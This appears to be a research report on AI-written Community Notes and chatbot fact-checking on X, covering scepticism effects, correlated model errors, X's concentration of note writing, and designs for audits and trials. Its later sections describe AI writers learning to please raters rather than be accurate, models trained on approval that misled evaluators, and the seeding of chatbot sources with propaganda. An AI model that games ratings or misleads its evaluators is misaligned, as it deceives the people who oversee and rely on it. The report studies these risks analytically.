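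But the effects in the United States had disappeared when the team surveyed participants again a week later. Trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions mostly didn't change. Each participant saw only one set of posts, so the study can't show whether scepticism builds up with daily exposure or wears off as people get used to corrections, although people often cite it as evidence about repeated warnings. An *Author Correction* (2024) lists Facebook/Meta funding as a competing interest. The acknowledgments had already mentioned the funding.

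The two spillovers probably differ because people made their judgments in different settings. Pennycook's participants could see which headlines had labels, so a missing label seemed to suggest that a headline was true. Hoes's participants judged statements without labels just after a reminder that misinformation exists. The same person could experience both effects, believing an unlabelled post on X a little more and a newspaper report an hour later a little less.

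### Doubting more without judging better

Corrections can look successful when they have only made readers more sceptical of everything. Suppose readers believe 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and after months of seeing corrections they believe 50% and 30%. Belief in false claims has fallen by a quarter, but discernment, the gap between belief in true and false claims, is still 20 points.

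Signal detection theory distinguishes this kind of change from a real improvement in judgment. True claims seem more plausible to a reader than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves whose centres are a short distance apart. The distance between the centres is the reader's sensitivity. The reader believes any claim that seems more plausible than a certain threshold.

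Sensitivity and the threshold are both calculated from z-scores. A percentage's z-score is its position on a standard bell curve, which is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60%, −0.25 for 40% and −0.52 for 30%. Sensitivity is the z-score for true claims minus the z-score for false ones. The threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves, is the average of the two z-scores with the sign reversed.

| | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment | Sensitivity | Threshold |
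|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.51 | 0 |
| General scepticism | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Better judgment | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.78 | 0.14 |

In the second row, sensitivity has hardly changed, but the threshold has risen, so a claim has to seem more plausible before the reader accepts it. In the third row, most of the change is in sensitivity.

Whether a higher threshold for believing claims does harm depends on how many of the claims people read are false. If a reader sees 1,000 claims and half are false, the reader judges 600 correctly both before and after becoming more sceptical. If only 100 are false, the number judged correctly falls from 600 (540 true claims believed and 60 false ones doubted) to 520. Getting better at telling true claims from false ones would instead have raised it to 610.

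People may already be too sceptical. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. Corrections that make people more sceptical of news in general would make them even worse at recognising true news.

### An early AI fact-checker that was unsure about the truth

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, by Matthew DeVerna and three co-authors, shows how a checker that is good at spotting falsehoods can still mislead people. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, on 40 political headlines, half of them true:

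| | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The model flagged 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, puts the model's overall accuracy at 52% when "unsure" answers are counted as wrong.

Americans in one group then said whether they believed each headline after seeing ChatGPT's answer. Compared with people who saw only the headlines, they were 12.75 points less likely to believe the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and 9.12 points more likely to believe the two false headlines it was unsure about. Participants may have taken an unsure answer as a sign that the story could be true, but two headlines are too few to say much about why.

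Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely because readers became 15.6 points more likely to believe true headlines. Their belief in false headlines hardly changed. ChatGPT did worst at confirming true headlines, which was the main way the human fact-checks helped.

Newer models do much better, as He and colleagues showed in experiments with chatbots built on GPT 5.1, but the model may not account for all of the improvement. Their participants rated each headline before and after questioning the chatbot, which may have encouraged them to change their answers. DeVerna's team instead compared separate groups of people who had only read a short text.

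Wrong and inconclusive verdicts from the newer chatbots also shifted trust. Researchers call the loss of belief in accurate content after a mistaken warning the "tainted truth" effect, and it doesn't depend on AI. Better models make mistaken warnings rarer, but a confident mistake can still make a reader doubt something true.

### The missing "true" verdict

Fact-checkers and volunteers mostly correct falsehoods, but people can also wrongly doubt accurate information. Wack and Warren used requests to Grok to estimate how often the posts people question are true. From a sample of 47,899 queries in January and February 2026, they dropped deleted posts and replies to other posts, which left 29,294 posts. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok had given a clear true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% true.

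The share of questioned posts that were accurate was similar across subjects, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science, climate and the environment. It hardly changed when the researchers removed questions that seemed to be jokes or mockery. When they recalculated it using Perplexity's judgments on a smaller sample as the standard, they got 50.2%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Two AI systems can make the same mistakes, but they would need to make many of them, all in one direction, to change the basic finding that this share is large.

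The result is weaker evidence about doubt, because someone who types "@grok is this true?" may doubt the post, but may also hope it is true or want to check it before sharing. The sample includes only people who asked publicly using one of four English phrases. Wack and Warren also didn't observe whether anyone changed their mind after reading Grok's answer.

Volunteers or AI accounts had written a Community Note on 15.6% of the questioned posts, but a note was displayed on 3.3% of the posts. Among posts that Grok judged true, 89.6% had no note, displayed or not, and 1.6% had a displayed note calling them misleading.

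To defend accurate posts, contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was *not* misleading, or 27.3% of all the notes on these posts. X displayed none of them, because its scoring code lets only notes that call a post misleading earn the "helpful" status required for display. Twitter stopped giving any status to notes that defend a post in March 2022, after raters often said that the posts didn't need a note. It later let raters reject such notes again but has not restored the "helpful" status, though X's documentation says it plans to.

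Wack and Warren suggest that X test showing notes that confirm a post, if they meet the usual standard of agreement. Raters seem willing to support such notes. On the questioned posts, 60.6% of ratings on confirming notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% on notes that called a post misleading.

But the same data give a strong reason for caution, because contributors who vouched for a post were right about half the time by Grok's standard. Of the confirming notes on posts with a clear Grok verdict, 1,046 were on posts Grok judged true and 1,037 were on posts it judged false, which is no better than choosing questioned posts at random. Raters also liked the notes on false posts slightly more, rating them "helpful" 62.2% of the time, against 58.6% for notes on true posts. Notes that called a post misleading were much better targeted, since 4,238 were on posts Grok judged false and 1,674 were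 on posts it judged true.

Bridging might filter out many of the bad confirmations, since these figures are simple shares of ratings and don't show whether opposing sides agreed. Some people may also write confirming notes to argue against someone else's correction, and might take more care if readers could see the notes. Still, if habits don't change, displaying these notes could mark many false posts as accurate.

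AI note writers widen the imbalance because X's interface lets them submit only notes that call a post misleading, as Purnell found. Based on Wack and Warren's annual totals, confirming notes fell from 23.9% of all notes in 2024 to 18.7% in 2025 and 13.7% in the first nine months of 2026. AI accounts can't be the only cause, since the decline began before they wrote many notes, but their growth must have added to it. The public never saw confirming notes, but raters do, so raters now see fewer arguments for leaving a post alone.

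Professional fact-checkers publish few confirmations either. Between 1995 and 2025, 39 organisations checked about 116,000 claims and rated 8% of them true. The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Fact-checkers choose claims that look wrong, which is a sensible use of limited time if the aim is to stop falsehoods. Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers questions from its readers, rated 73.7% of its claims true. So "true" verdicts seem to be more common when the public picks the claims than when fact-checkers do.

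### Can chatbots make up for it?

Chatbots answer whatever people ask, so they routinely confirm true posts. Grok confirmed 9,785 posts in Wack and Warren's 10% sample over two months, which suggests up to about 1,700 a day. X displayed roughly 230 notes a day on average in the months up to May, all of which labelled posts as misleading.

There is decent evidence that confirming true information works. In DeVerna's experiment, confirmation accounted for most of the benefit of human fact-checks. In Pennycook's experiment, people were more willing to share true headlines stamped "TRUE" (46.0%) than the same headlines without stamps (40.9%). Wack and Warren cite a four-country experiment in which people were more willing to engage with fact-checks framed as confirming a claim than refuting one.

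Labelling some true headlines can make people less willing to share the others, though. When some headlines had "TRUE" stamps, people's willingness to share true headlines without one fell to 35.2%. If those reactions stayed the same at any level of coverage, "TRUE" labels would increase the overall sharing of true headlines only if they covered about half of those headlines or more. No note programme covers close to that share. Chatbot verdicts largely avoid this problem because anyone can ask about any post, so a missing Grok reply usually means that nobody asked.

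The larger obstacle is that few people see Grok's replies, and some of those replies confirm false posts. A chatbot can restore a person's belief in an accurate post they ask about, and probably does so more often than it misleads them. It does little for people who never ask, or for accurate reports that someone doubts without thinking to check. No experiment seems to have given some people only corrections and others both corrections and confirmations over several weeks, then compared their belief in other true news.

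Platforms could bring confirmations to more people without creating a new kind of note. They could label a post only after many users have asked about it, so that labels appear where doubt is greatest. They would still need to check those confirmations carefully, because an error would make a popular falsehood look officially endorsed.

### Does repeated AI help make people better judges?

Gaps in fact-checking coverage would matter less if people learned from AI fact-checks how to assess claims themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) looked for such learning in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. In three sessions, held two weeks apart, 67 people from the United States and Britain judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated.

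In each session, people first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which used web searches and up to nine rounds of conversation to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items without help.

People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 points while they had the chatbot's help. But their accuracy on the new items afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The whole decline came from fake items, which people increasingly accepted as real, while their accuracy on real items stayed about the same. Participants seem to have become less watchful rather than more sceptical in general.

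The claim in the paper's title is better supported than its warning that AI "may ultimately degrade" people's abilities. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the margin of error included no change. Accuracy fell more when measured right after a conversation, when people may have been tired or still expecting help. No comparison group did the same task without AI, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. The researchers had also removed every item that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so people had good reason to rely on it.

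Participants were poor judges of their own progress. The researchers classed 27% of them as initially sceptical but later feeling that the AI was teaching them, although the group as a whole wasn't improving. The share of participants' messages that agreed with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last.

How the chatbot talked may matter. In an exploratory analysis of the fake items, people were slightly less accurate during the conversation when the chatbot asked guiding questions, but they did better on their own afterwards. Chatbot verdicts and Community Notes usually give the answer at once, which suits someone scrolling through a feed but gives them little practice in judging the next claim themselves.

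## What follows when a few AI systems write most of the notes?

X's own software now writes more than half of the notes that X displays, and the company's chatbot, Grok, answers people who ask whether a post is true. A mistake or slant in one family of models can therefore reach readers through both. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and X publishes enough data for outsiders to study the programme. But raters can judge only proposed notes, and small groups have tried to sway the ratings.

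### Who runs the AI accounts?

In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote half of the displayed notes. It called the accounts anonymous and said that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". The public data gave little reason to doubt this, since contributors appear under pseudonyms that X assigns, mostly bird names. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address who wasn't already a contributor could set up an AI writer, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and X couldn't see how the developer had built it.

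Some of the accounts fit the description. The bot that wrote the first displayed AI note ran on Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude, and nathanpmyoung thanks the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation for funding the work. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, another developer, alexmahadevan, publicly shows what a bot named Kind Raspberry Chickadee does each day.

In September 2026, however, X's team published its paper on the Community Writer, along with code that lists the accounts the software has used. DiResta and Mantzarlis (2026) report in *Briefing*, an article for Indicator, that six of these accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes that month and 55% of all displayed notes. Community Notes was supposed to let users, rather than the company, make decisions about misinformation. DiResta and Mantzarlis argue that X has taken back much of that power.

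X's Community Writer has few outside competitors left. Miller and colleagues found that only 19 of the 65 accounts that began X's entry process remained active. If X's six accounts are among the 19, outsiders run the other 13, which together write less than a tenth of the AI notes. AI writers other than X's write 64% of their notes on posts from the smallest feed and 31% on posts from the next smallest, so the Community Writer has little AI competition on posts that appear only in the larger feeds.

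Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer gets no special treatment. It runs separately from the company's internal systems, uses the public interface, and faces the same tests and quotas as any other AI writer. DiResta points to a cost advantage. In June the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, of which about 3,600, or one in 66, were displayed. An outsider would have to pay for that many drafts and for searching posts on X, which are among the sources that notes cite most. X's engineers can do both for free.

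Better writing doesn't seem to explain the dominance. Counting deleted notes, X displays about 9% of the notes its own accounts propose. That rate is similar to those of other leading bots and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

R Street's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* praises X's model as "permissionless, distributed". Note writing is no longer distributed, although almost anyone can still join. This isn't automatically bad for accuracy, because one well-funded writer with strict source checks may make fewer mistakes than thirty hobbyists. But any mistake it makes regularly will appear across half of the displayed notes.

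### Does a Grok reply count as a second opinion?

The Community Writer drafts its notes with Grok 4.20 and with CN Grok, a version that X trained for Community Notes. Another customised Grok model screens the drafts. If someone reads one of these notes, asks Grok whether the post is true, and gets the same answer, they may think that two sources have confirmed it.

What the agreement is worth depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Statisticians estimate the number of independent checkers that a group amounts to as

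n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of checkers and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one checker's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always go wrong together. Five checkers whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent ones. A hundred such checkers would be worth only 1.25.

The correlation between real models' errors is below 0.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is similar to checking that a source supports a note. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such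 case.

Models from the same family have more in common. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI systems that label products for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Suppose two checkers each get about 10% of posts wrong and can answer only "true" or "false". The table shows how often they are wrong when they agree.

| Correlation between errors | Independent checkers that five are worth | Chance that a verdict is wrong when two checkers agree on it |
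|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 0.34 (different families) | 2.1 | 4.6% |
| 0.53 (same family) | 1.6 | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.5% |

A fully independent second opinion would cut the risk of error from 10% to about 1%, but one from the same model family cuts it only to about 6%. A Grok reply that agrees with a Grok-written note therefore adds some evidence, but much less than an independent source would. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between errors in notes and errors in Grok replies. It could be higher than in the product study, because both systems can search the same posts on X. If one of them reads the other's answer, as Grok apparently did with the draft note about the Boston rally, their agreement adds no evidence.

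Asking a different company's chatbot is a limited check, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a résumé-rating task. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. Consulting a rival chatbot may therefore become less useful as all of them improve.

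### Training a writer on past ratings

To train an AI note writer on ratings, developers start with a general language model and adjust it until it tends to produce more notes like the ones people found helpful. Li and colleagues sketch one way to do this, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A separate model predicts how raters with various viewpoints would rate a draft. The system uses those predictions to calculate the draft's likely helpfulness score under X's bridging rule, and the writer gets that score as its reward. Miller and colleagues don't say exactly how X trained CN Grok on what people had found helpful.

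The Community Writer's helpfulness filter and post selector also learn from earlier outcomes. The filter is the customised Grok model that screens drafts. The selector is a small neural network that predicts which posts will get a displayed note, partly from how notes on the same author's earlier posts fared.

Such a system may learn to please raters rather than to be accurate. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to become harder to spot as models become able to assemble respectable-looking evidence for almost any claim. In an experiment described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on human approval learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering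 task, this was partly because the models' explanations were often unconvincing.

That experiment used older models on reading questions and programming problems. Community Notes has better defences, since raters can open the links and a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Those defences work best against slant, and raters could still miss a false detail that neither side has a reason to doubt. We can't tell how often that happens without an independent audit of displayed AI notes.

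The other worry is that an AI writer learns to avoid contested posts. Suppose it writes notes on 1,000 posts, 800 of them uncontroversial and 200 contested. X displays 12% of the notes on the first group and 3% of those on the second, for a total of 102 notes, or 10.2%. If the writer drops the contested posts, its success rate rises to 12%, which can earn it a larger daily quota. X then displays only 96 of its notes, and none of them are on contested posts.

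The post selector could learn to skip posts by particular people. If one camp reliably blocks notes on a politician's posts, few of those notes will be displayed, which may lead the selector to skip the politician's next post. X has limited this risk in several ways. It turns the selector off for the smallest feed, where several users have asked for a note, and it loosens the helpfulness filter when demand is high. In training, a displayed note counts as a success whoever wrote it, so when volunteers get a note approved on a difficult post, the selector also learns that such notes can be approved.

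Even so, the selector filters out about a quarter of the posts in the largest feed where a human-written note was displayed, so it misses many posts that raters could agree about. AI writers as a group still write about politics, and Purnell found that their political notes did better than human ones. But a writer that picked the least divisive political posts would get that result too.

The Community Writer also learns from its own recent record. A filter compares new drafts with past successes and failures, and it counts deleted notes as failures. Since the Community Writer can delete a note after three ratings, a few early objections might turn that note into an example of what not to write. X tries to prevent overreaction by instructing the filter to reject a draft only if it matches a specific pattern in past failures.

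X's answer to these concerns is that the community stays in charge. Users' requests determine which posts AI writers see, past ratings shape what the Community Writer produces, and only people's ratings can put a note on display. Miller and colleagues describe AI writers as "subject to human authority". This is a good answer to the fear that X's software could publish anything, because raters can refuse any note, but they have less control over what gets written. Nobody votes on the posts that the selector skips, and a reader who sees a post without a note can't tell whether the software classified it as accurate or predicted that raters would disagree. The software also learns mainly the preferences of the most active raters, who differ from ordinary readers.

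### The owner's posts and the owner's chatbot

SpaceXAI, which employs the Community Writer's developers, also develops Grok. Elon Musk controls both SpaceXAI and X, and he is also a political figure with 241.5 million followers. According to The Straits Times, he has said that Community Notes can correct everybody on X, including him, but the four false midterm claims that NewsGuard traced to him had no notes. DiResta also names him among those who amplified the rumour about the Los Angeles ballot count.

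This isn't evidence that X protects its owner, because raters split over political claims no matter who posts them, and that alone would keep most notes off Musk's posts. But if the selector learns from that history, the software could propose fewer notes on his posts without anyone at X intending it. Outsiders could check by comparing how often the Community Writer proposes notes on his posts and on similar posts by others.

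Grok's replies are easier for the company to change, and they have changed abruptly. In May 2025 the chatbot began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, then called xAI, said someone had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company began publishing the instructions. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The company apologised and blamed an update that had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by X users. In both cases a small change affected replies across the platform within hours, and the public saw those replies without raters assessing them first.

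A similar change to the models that write notes would meet more resistance, since raters would reject extreme notes. A subtle change, such as a slight preference for certain sources, would be much harder to notice.

### Pressure on raters and sources

Groups outside the company have also tried to steer Community Notes. Indicator found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect, and regularly wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Notes disappeared from 84 posts at a higher rate than usual. The group sometimes failed, and some of its objections were right. Nobody has established who organised it.

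Disrupting the whole programme would take far more people. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings and added raters who marked down every note good enough to display. When these bad raters made up less than about a tenth of all raters, X's filter for unreliable raters removed most of them. At about 12%, they shifted the apparent consensus so far that the filter stopped catching them, and the algorithm displayed none of the helpful notes. On X that would mean thousands of committed accounts. Suppressing chosen notes is easier, because a handful of bad ratings can push a note that is just above the display threshold below it.

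Laprevotte cites research on a subtler form of manipulation, in which accounts build up different political profiles so that their matching ratings look like agreement across the political divide. X has gradually tightened its rating thresholds, which makes manipulation harder but also leaves more good notes undecided. Attackers may also be able to exploit the Community Writer's early deletion of notes. A few accounts that seem to come from different sides could vote a note down within minutes, and the software might delete it before other raters arrived. No one has reported this happening.

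Manipulators can also target the sources that AI systems use. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, about a third of the time. The network publishes millions of articles that hardly anyone reads, apparently so that AI systems will find them. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a much smaller problem, with chatbots repeating disinformation in 5% of answers and citing the network in 8%. This happened mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered.

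That explanation should worry people who run note writers. DiResta found that many official websites block bots, which creates such gaps, while propagandists have good reason to let bots in. The Community Writer's strictest source check, which compares screenshots, applies only to posts with pictures or video. CN Grok also receives a list of the X posts that users most often suggested as sources when they asked for a note. A coordinated group could get a misleading post onto that list by all suggesting it, though the model would have to accept it and raters would still see the link.

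### What openness makes possible

Outsiders discovered most of these problems because X publishes so much. Indicator could identify the British group because X releases its notes and ratings. X has also released the Community Writer's code for anyone to use, including the prompts for its writers and filters and the code for training the post selector. A researcher can therefore check which information determines whether the software skips a post. Anyone who thinks the Community Writer has neglected a subject can use the shared interface to run a competing writer, as DiResta did for elections, and human raters will judge both by the same rule.

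This openness has gaps. The public data showed which accounts were automated but not who operated them, so for about a year readers and researchers could see the number of AI notes growing without knowing that X wrote most of them. A public label naming each AI writer's operator would have prevented this. Miller and colleagues also don't mention releasing the custom Grok models, which contain whatever the system has learned about what raters like. X prohibits others from using its interfaces or content to train a foundation model, so a competitor may not be able to train a writer in the same way.

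Publishing the algorithm also helps people who want to manipulate it, because they can work out how many ratings a note needs and which ratings would block it. But keeping it secret wouldn't stop a group from voting notes down, and would make the group much harder to catch.

Meta, by comparison, hasn't yet released the ratings and other records that its Oversight Board expects, and the data feed that Mantzarlis found contains only notes that Meta had already displayed. Truong and colleagues had to simulate ratings with X's code because neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its data. If five accounts were voting down notes on a party's Facebook posts, outsiders couldn't see the votes or the accounts.

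## What evidence would show whether more AI-written context helps or harms?

The most useful evidence would come from a platform that hid AI-written notes from randomly chosen users for several months, then compared their beliefs, trust and sharing with everyone else's. Nobody seems to have published such a study. That experiment wouldn't show whether the notes are accurate or whether volunteers are leaving, so a full answer also needs an expert audit of the notes and a comparison between whole communities.

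### The effect to measure

Suppose AI accounts go from writing a tenth of displayed notes to writing half, roughly as they did on X between the end of 2025 and May 2026. The effect of that rise is the gap between what happened to readers and what would have happened on the same platform, in the same months, if AI had stayed at a tenth:

effect = outcome with the rise − outcome without the rise

Nobody can observe the second term, so researchers have to find people, posts or countries that can stand in for it.

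Whether more AI-written context helps or harms depends on what readers would have seen without it. An experiment that compares AI notes with no notes could make AI look very useful even if most of its notes replace ones volunteers would have written.

Some effects also reach people who never read an AI note. If volunteers lose interest, everyone gets fewer human notes. If authors come to expect quick corrections, they may post more carefully. Comparing readers who see AI notes with readers who don't would miss both effects, because the two groups depend on the same volunteers and follow the same authors.

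### Five outcomes

A full evaluation would track:

- the accuracy of displayed notes, as the share that experts find wrong, counted separately for AI and human notes;
- belief in true and in false claims, from surveys that ask people whether they agree with specific statements;
- the match between trust and reliability, from showing people notes that experts have already checked and asking how likely each one is to be right;
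- the spread of false posts, as the total views and reposts of a sample chosen without regard to whether the posts had notes;
- the retention of volunteers, as the share of raters and human writers still active six months after they start, on the left and on the right.

A post can be literally true and still leave readers with a false idea, so asking them "is this post accurate?" can miss the good that a note does. In *Birdwatch*, a paper on Twitter's pilot programme, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) asked people whether they agreed with statements that summed up what a misleading post claimed. Notes substantially changed those answers, but ratings of the post's accuracy did not pick up the effect. Studies of AI-written context should use similar statements and include claims from posts without notes, because labels on some false posts can make the unlabelled ones more believable.

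Researchers would have to track over time both how accurate the notes are and how much readers trust them. Suppose experts find that 97% of displayed notes are right, while readers on average give a note an 80% chance of being right. Readers then trust notes too little, by 17 points. If accuracy falls to 92% a year later and readers' estimate rises to 85%, the gap narrows to 7 points, but readers trust the notes more even though the notes are less reliable. Researchers would also have to check whether readers rate the wrong notes lower than the right ones.

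### Why the available numbers can't settle it

Display rates depend on volunteers' judgments of helpfulness, and also on when a note arrives and how many people see it. Someone who rates a second note on the same post may judge it using facts learned from the first, and Li and Bakker point out that nobody outside X knows the order in which a rater saw the notes. Chuai and colleagues found that displaying a note also changes the ratings that follow, so its final status partly reflects having been displayed.

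The experiments on AI labels and AI fact-checks measured reactions to one message or one short session, and the studies of how notes affect sharing used notes from before AI began writing them. None tested how months of AI-written notes affect a regular reader.

The growth of AI notes on X overlapped with a decline in volunteers that had already begun, a second scoring model, the launch of Collaborative Notes and an American election campaign. The increase in displayed notes that Miller and colleagues found after AI writers arrived therefore includes the effects of all of these. They also acknowledge that an AI writer can change over time, run several accounts and mix several methods within one account. For their June measurements, X froze the Community Writer's code, models and feeds for four weeks, which makes the results for that month clear but leaves nothing to compare them with.

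### A blind audit of displayed notes

An audit would randomly sample all the notes that X displayed over, say, three months, including those that later disappeared. About 30% do, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes on left-leaning users' posts disappear more often than notes on right-leaning users' posts. A sample of only the notes still visible would therefore be politically lopsided.

The organisers would remove each note's author and AI label, shuffle the notes, and give each one to two experts working separately. The experts would decide whether the note was true on the day X displayed it, whether its links support it, and whether it addresses the post's claim. A third expert would settle disagreements. The closest precedent is Matthew Allen's study of vaccine notes, in which medical professionals judged the notes.

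The number of notes needed depends on the expected error rate and the precision required. For an expected error rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,118

Checking about 1,100 notes would estimate a 3% error rate to within 1 percentage point either way. The Community Writer gets that many notes displayed in about nine days, but a sample from such a short period would reflect only the news at the time. An audit of this size would find about 34 wrong notes, too few to say much about particular subjects. If the notes were split evenly across five topics, the margin on each would be 2.2 points, so a measured rate of 3% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Experts would need to check about 1,500 AI notes and 1,500 human notes to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the error rates were 5% for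 AI and 3% for humans.

A larger sample wouldn't correct for strict or careless reviewers. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up doctors' consultations, describes an evaluation in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. In another comparison, reviewers reported invented details in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. Reviewers who find invented details in a fifth of physicians' notes are applying a severe standard, and nobody would know that if they had reviewed only the AI notes. An audit on X should therefore have the same experts review both human and AI notes.

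When errors are rare, false alarms can substantially inflate the measured error rate. Suppose 3% of notes are wrong, and experts catch 90% of those but also flag 2% of the correct ones. They would report an error rate of 4.6%, and about two in five of the notes they flagged would be correct.

The experts might also guess which notes are by AI, since Li and Bakker's AI notes were longer and harder to read than the human ones. AI and human writers also choose different posts, so a gap in accuracy could come from the subjects they cover. Restricting part of the sample to posts that had both kinds of note would help control for this.

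An audit of the notes X displays measures only their quality. It can't show how many posts with false claims have no note, or whether anyone believes the notes. NewsGuard's midterm study, which The Straits Times reported, started with false claims instead and found that most of the posts spreading them had no note, which could happen even if every displayed note were perfect.

### Withholding AI notes from random users or posts

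Twitter ran a simpler version of this experiment during the pilot. Wojcik and colleagues randomly assigned survey participants to see posts with or without notes. On Twitter itself, they compared sharing by people who saw notes with sharing by people who didn't. In a new experiment lasting months, X would choose accounts at random, show half of them every displayed note and the other half only notes written by people, and survey both groups at the start and every few months.

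Choosing at random which users can see an AI note measures its effect on each reader's beliefs, trust and sharing. It is less useful for measuring how far a post travels, because people who can't see the note keep passing the post to people who can. To measure spread, X would withhold the AI note from everyone on a random set of posts.

Small changes in trust take very large samples to detect. Suppose about half of users say they trust Community Notes, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1 point at the usual 5% significance level. Each group needs

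n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

people, or about 78,000 in all. Halving the change to be detected would quadruple the sample. Surveying the same people beforehand would reduce it. If answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7, about 20,000 people per group would be enough.

Those numbers hold only if one group sees the notes and the other doesn't, which is hard to arrange. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. In one of them, a filter meant to hide all offensive comments cut the number users saw by only 12%, and the researchers found no significant change in what people read, what they wrote or how often they visited. If a trial on X produced only 12% of the intended difference in exposure, a 1-point effect would shrink to 0.12 points,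 and each group would need about 2.7 million people.

Trial participants on X may see very few AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues report that posts in the largest feed offered to AI writers receive 8.1% of all post views. About 24,400 posts enter that feed each day, and about 130 of them end up displaying a note by the Community Writer. If those 130 drew only as many views each as the other posts in the feed, someone who scrolled past 100 posts a day would see one about every three weeks. If they drew ten times as many, that person would see one every two or three days. Both figures overestimate exposure, because many of the views come before the note appears. The trial should therefore concentrate on heavy users or on people who follow accounts that often get notes, although its results would then describe only them.

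People in the group without AI notes would still be somewhat affected by them. They would see screenshots, read replies that quote a note, and miss posts that authors deleted after a correction. Some would ask Grok for context instead. This would shrink the difference between the groups, so the trial would probably understate the notes' effect.

Withholding AI notes from some users also raises an ethical objection, because the platform would be hiding corrections that are probably right. X could limit the harm by keeping that group small, exempting notes about immediate dangers to health, and stopping early if the difference became clear. Most false posts on X have no note anyway, so the group without AI notes would lose only partial protection.

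When both of the Community Writer's models produced a note good enough to submit, X let the software submit the second note on a random 10% of posts, according to a footnote in Miller and colleagues' paper. Researchers could compare those posts with the other 90% to see whether a second AI note makes it more likely that a note is displayed, gets one displayed sooner, or takes ratings from volunteers' notes. The Community Writer proposed notes on about 40,000 posts in the four weeks studied, so at most 4,000 would have had a second. That is enough to detect a rise in the display rate from 9.1% to about 10.4%, but not a much smaller one. The comparison is between one AI note and two, so it can't show what happens without AI.

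X could easily run a larger experiment of the same kind. It controls the feeds that AI writers draw from, so it could leave out a random tenth of posts. If volunteers wrote more displayed notes per post on the omitted posts than on the rest, the difference would measure how many human notes AI displaces. Li and Bakker argue that nobody can randomly divide posts between human and AI writers on a live platform, because volunteers choose what to write about. This experiment would leave that choice to volunteers and randomize only which posts AI writers receive.

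Independent researchers have fewer options, and *Outer Limits* (2026) explains that they usually have to choose between observing a platform without random assignment and building an imitation of it. It offers a way to change what participants see in the real Reddit interface without showing the changes to anyone else, and tests it with 219 people. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) proposes modified feeds on open platforms that add warning labels for randomly chosen users or on randomly chosen posts, with likes and reposts recorded as usual. On X, a browser extension could hide AI notes from consenting users by checking each note's detail page, where X marks AI authorship. Participants would know they were in a study, though, and few such projects could recruit 78,000 people.

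### Introducing AI writers one language at a time

When volunteers leave, it affects the whole community, so researchers have to compare communities. A platform could let AI writers into some languages or countries months before others. Researchers would then subtract the change in the communities still waiting from the change in those that had started.

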